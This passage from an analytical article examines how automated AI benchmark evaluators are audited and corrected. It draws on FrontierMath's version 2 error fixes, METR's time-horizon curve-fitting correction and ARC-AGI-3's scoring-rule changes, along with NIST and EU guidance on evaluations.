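The people who built an evaluator can see its private tasks, answer key and code, but they may share the assumptions that caused the fault, and they can't see what a model learned in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Only Anthropic could examine the training data, so METR asked it whether the model had been trained on the public tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of them. METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorised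 answers, and it suspects that a handful of tasks happened to suit the model.

A laboratory that competes on a benchmark can examine its own models' training data and transcripts, and it may have the expertise to check very hard tasks. But it has more to gain from reporting correct answers that the grader rejected than wrong answers that the grader passed. A competitor can also have close ties to the benchmark itself, as OpenAI does with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see all the problems and solutions except for 50 questions held back for independent testing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced its model o3, which scored just over 25% when other models scored less than 2%.

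Outsiders have no score to defend, but they depend on what the builder publishes. METR publishes its analysis code and data. *How to game the METR plot* used information about the tasks to point out that only 14 of them took people between one and four hours, the range leading models had reached in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a laboratory could have raised its result by training on similar work, even by accident. In a discussion of another outside analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one participant noted that the public data had too little information per task to support part of the model.

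Builders who can't publish everything can still give outsiders something to check. CAISI suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks, the settings for each run, and the method for reviewing transcripts.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance gives little help in deciding when to audit an automated evaluator. In January 2026, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, released a draft called NIST AI 800-2. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. The description doesn't mention any signal that should prompt an audit of the evaluator.

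The EU's AI Act is binding but less specific. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act doesn't specify what these evaluations should involve. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework likewise calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools but doesn't define how much evaluation is enough. A provider could therefore use a respected benchmark, document it carefully and still report scores from a faulty grader.

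NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, published a best-practice document on automated evaluations in July. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2, for the additional problems of testing agents.

### What to do with the old scores

Once an audit confirms a fault, the team has to decide what happens to the scores it has already published.

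| Response | Effect on comparisons over time |
|---|---|
| Repair the evaluator and score only new systems | Old and new scores carry the same name but are no longer comparable |
| Repair the evaluator and rescore stored outputs | The whole series stays comparable, provided the tasks haven't changed |
| Publish a new version | A new series begins, and systems tested on both versions can link it to the old one |
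| Retire the benchmark | The series ends, and the old scores keep their errors |

Rescoring is usually the best choice when the fault lies in the grading or the analysis and the team has kept the outputs. If the task itself was wrong, rescoring can't show what a system would have done with the right one, so the team has to run the systems again.

### FrontierMath: a new version

Epoch AI warned readers of errors in FrontierMath about a month before corrected scores were ready. On 11 May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were correct but postponed corrected scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly.

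Version 2 appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. That is more than the AI-assisted review had flagged by May, so the early count was not an upper limit. Epoch may have found further errors or counted less serious ones.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the models' ranking stayed similar. This suggests that the old version had mostly rejected correct answers. If all 147 faulty problems had rejected correct answers, no honest solver could have scored above 58%. A saturation trigger would not have helped early on, because even o3's 25% was far below that ceiling.

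Adding a fixed number of points to old scores doesn't convert them to new ones, because a grader's errors can lower some models' scores more than others. Suppose a grader rejects every answer to 42% of the problems, and those problems are as hard as the rest. A model that can solve 20% of the benchmark then scores about 12%, a loss of 8 points, while a model that can solve 90% scores about 52%, a loss of 38 points.

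A before-and-after comparison can also reflect changes other than the correction. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article, reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier rose from about 35% before the update to 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. Its figures come from secondary leaderboards. But Epoch corrected only 12 problems in that tier and removed seven. A score of 35% on the original 50 problems is about 18 correct answers. Even if the model had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have solved 30 of the remaining 43, or 70%. The corrections could explain nearly all of the rise only in this extreme case, so different test settings or chance probably contributed. Running the same model on both versions with the same settings would separate these effects.

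### METR: the same results, analysed again

METR's correction of March 2026 concerned the analysis of its results. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Until 3 March, the calculation also penalised steep curves, which METR calls a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat.

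A flatter curve can raise the time horizon of a strong model. If a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, its estimated 50% time horizon is 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope of the curve. This is 8 hours if β is 1, but 9.3 hours if β is 0.9. The estimate rises by 17% even though the model has solved no more tasks.

The mistake stayed the same, but its effect grew as models improved. A model with a short horizon fails many of METR's harder tasks, and those failures constrain the curve. The best recent models have horizons close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, so the shape of the curve matters more. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier language models less. METR had kept the results, so it could correct all the estimates without running any model again.

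A 20% error is small compared with the uncertainty in any one estimate, since METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. It matters more for the trend, because it raised the newest models' estimates more than the older ones'. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% error equals five to six weeks of progress.

METR then looked for other weaknesses in the analysis. In one test, it altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Better results should never lower a score, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve and raising the estimate. Any team can run this kind of test before release, because it needs no gold labels.

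Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' estimated 50% horizons by up to 35%, though most results stayed within the published intervals. METR reported these alternatives alongside its standard method. Switching curves whenever another looked slightly better would have changed the whole series repeatedly, and a team could be tempted to choose the curve that gave its preferred result.

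When METR changed its tasks, it published a new version. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR's tracker still shows the estimates from version 1.0, so readers can see how much changing the tasks alters the trend. A weakness of the new version is that METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

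### ARC-AGI-3: a new scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which developed the benchmark, changed two parts of the scoring rule on 14 April 2026, within weeks of the benchmark's release.

The first change made the median human player the standard for each level, instead of the second-best. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck had affected the old standard. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing that it would. Most games also had only about ten players, so the second-best result depends heavily on who took part, while the median is steadier.

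The second change raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% of the human standard. Suppose a game has five equally weighted levels, and a system beats the standard by a wide margin on four but scores 60% on the fifth. Its average would be 92% under the old limit, which gave no credit for the extra efficiency on the other four. With the new limit, that credit makes up for the weak level, and the system reaches 100%.

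The changes also altered what a perfect score means. The Foundation states that a system scoring 100% has matched or beaten the median human's efficiency on every level. That doesn't follow under the new limit, which was partly meant to let strong levels compensate for a weak one. Matching the median player is also easier than matching the second-best.

According to the Foundation, the net effect was to raise scores by 0.5 percentage points for both people and AI. That is negligible for a person who scores 90%, but leading AI systems scored below 1% at the time, so half a point could have doubled a system's score.

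ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) shows that the Foundation released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on the same day as the new scoring rule. If a system's score on the public games changed that week, the cause could be the rule, the games or the system. If the Foundation kept the action counts from old games, it could isolate the effect of the rule by applying both rules to those games. Changing the rule and the games on different dates would have made their effects easier to separate, although making both changes early left fewer old scores to reinterpret.
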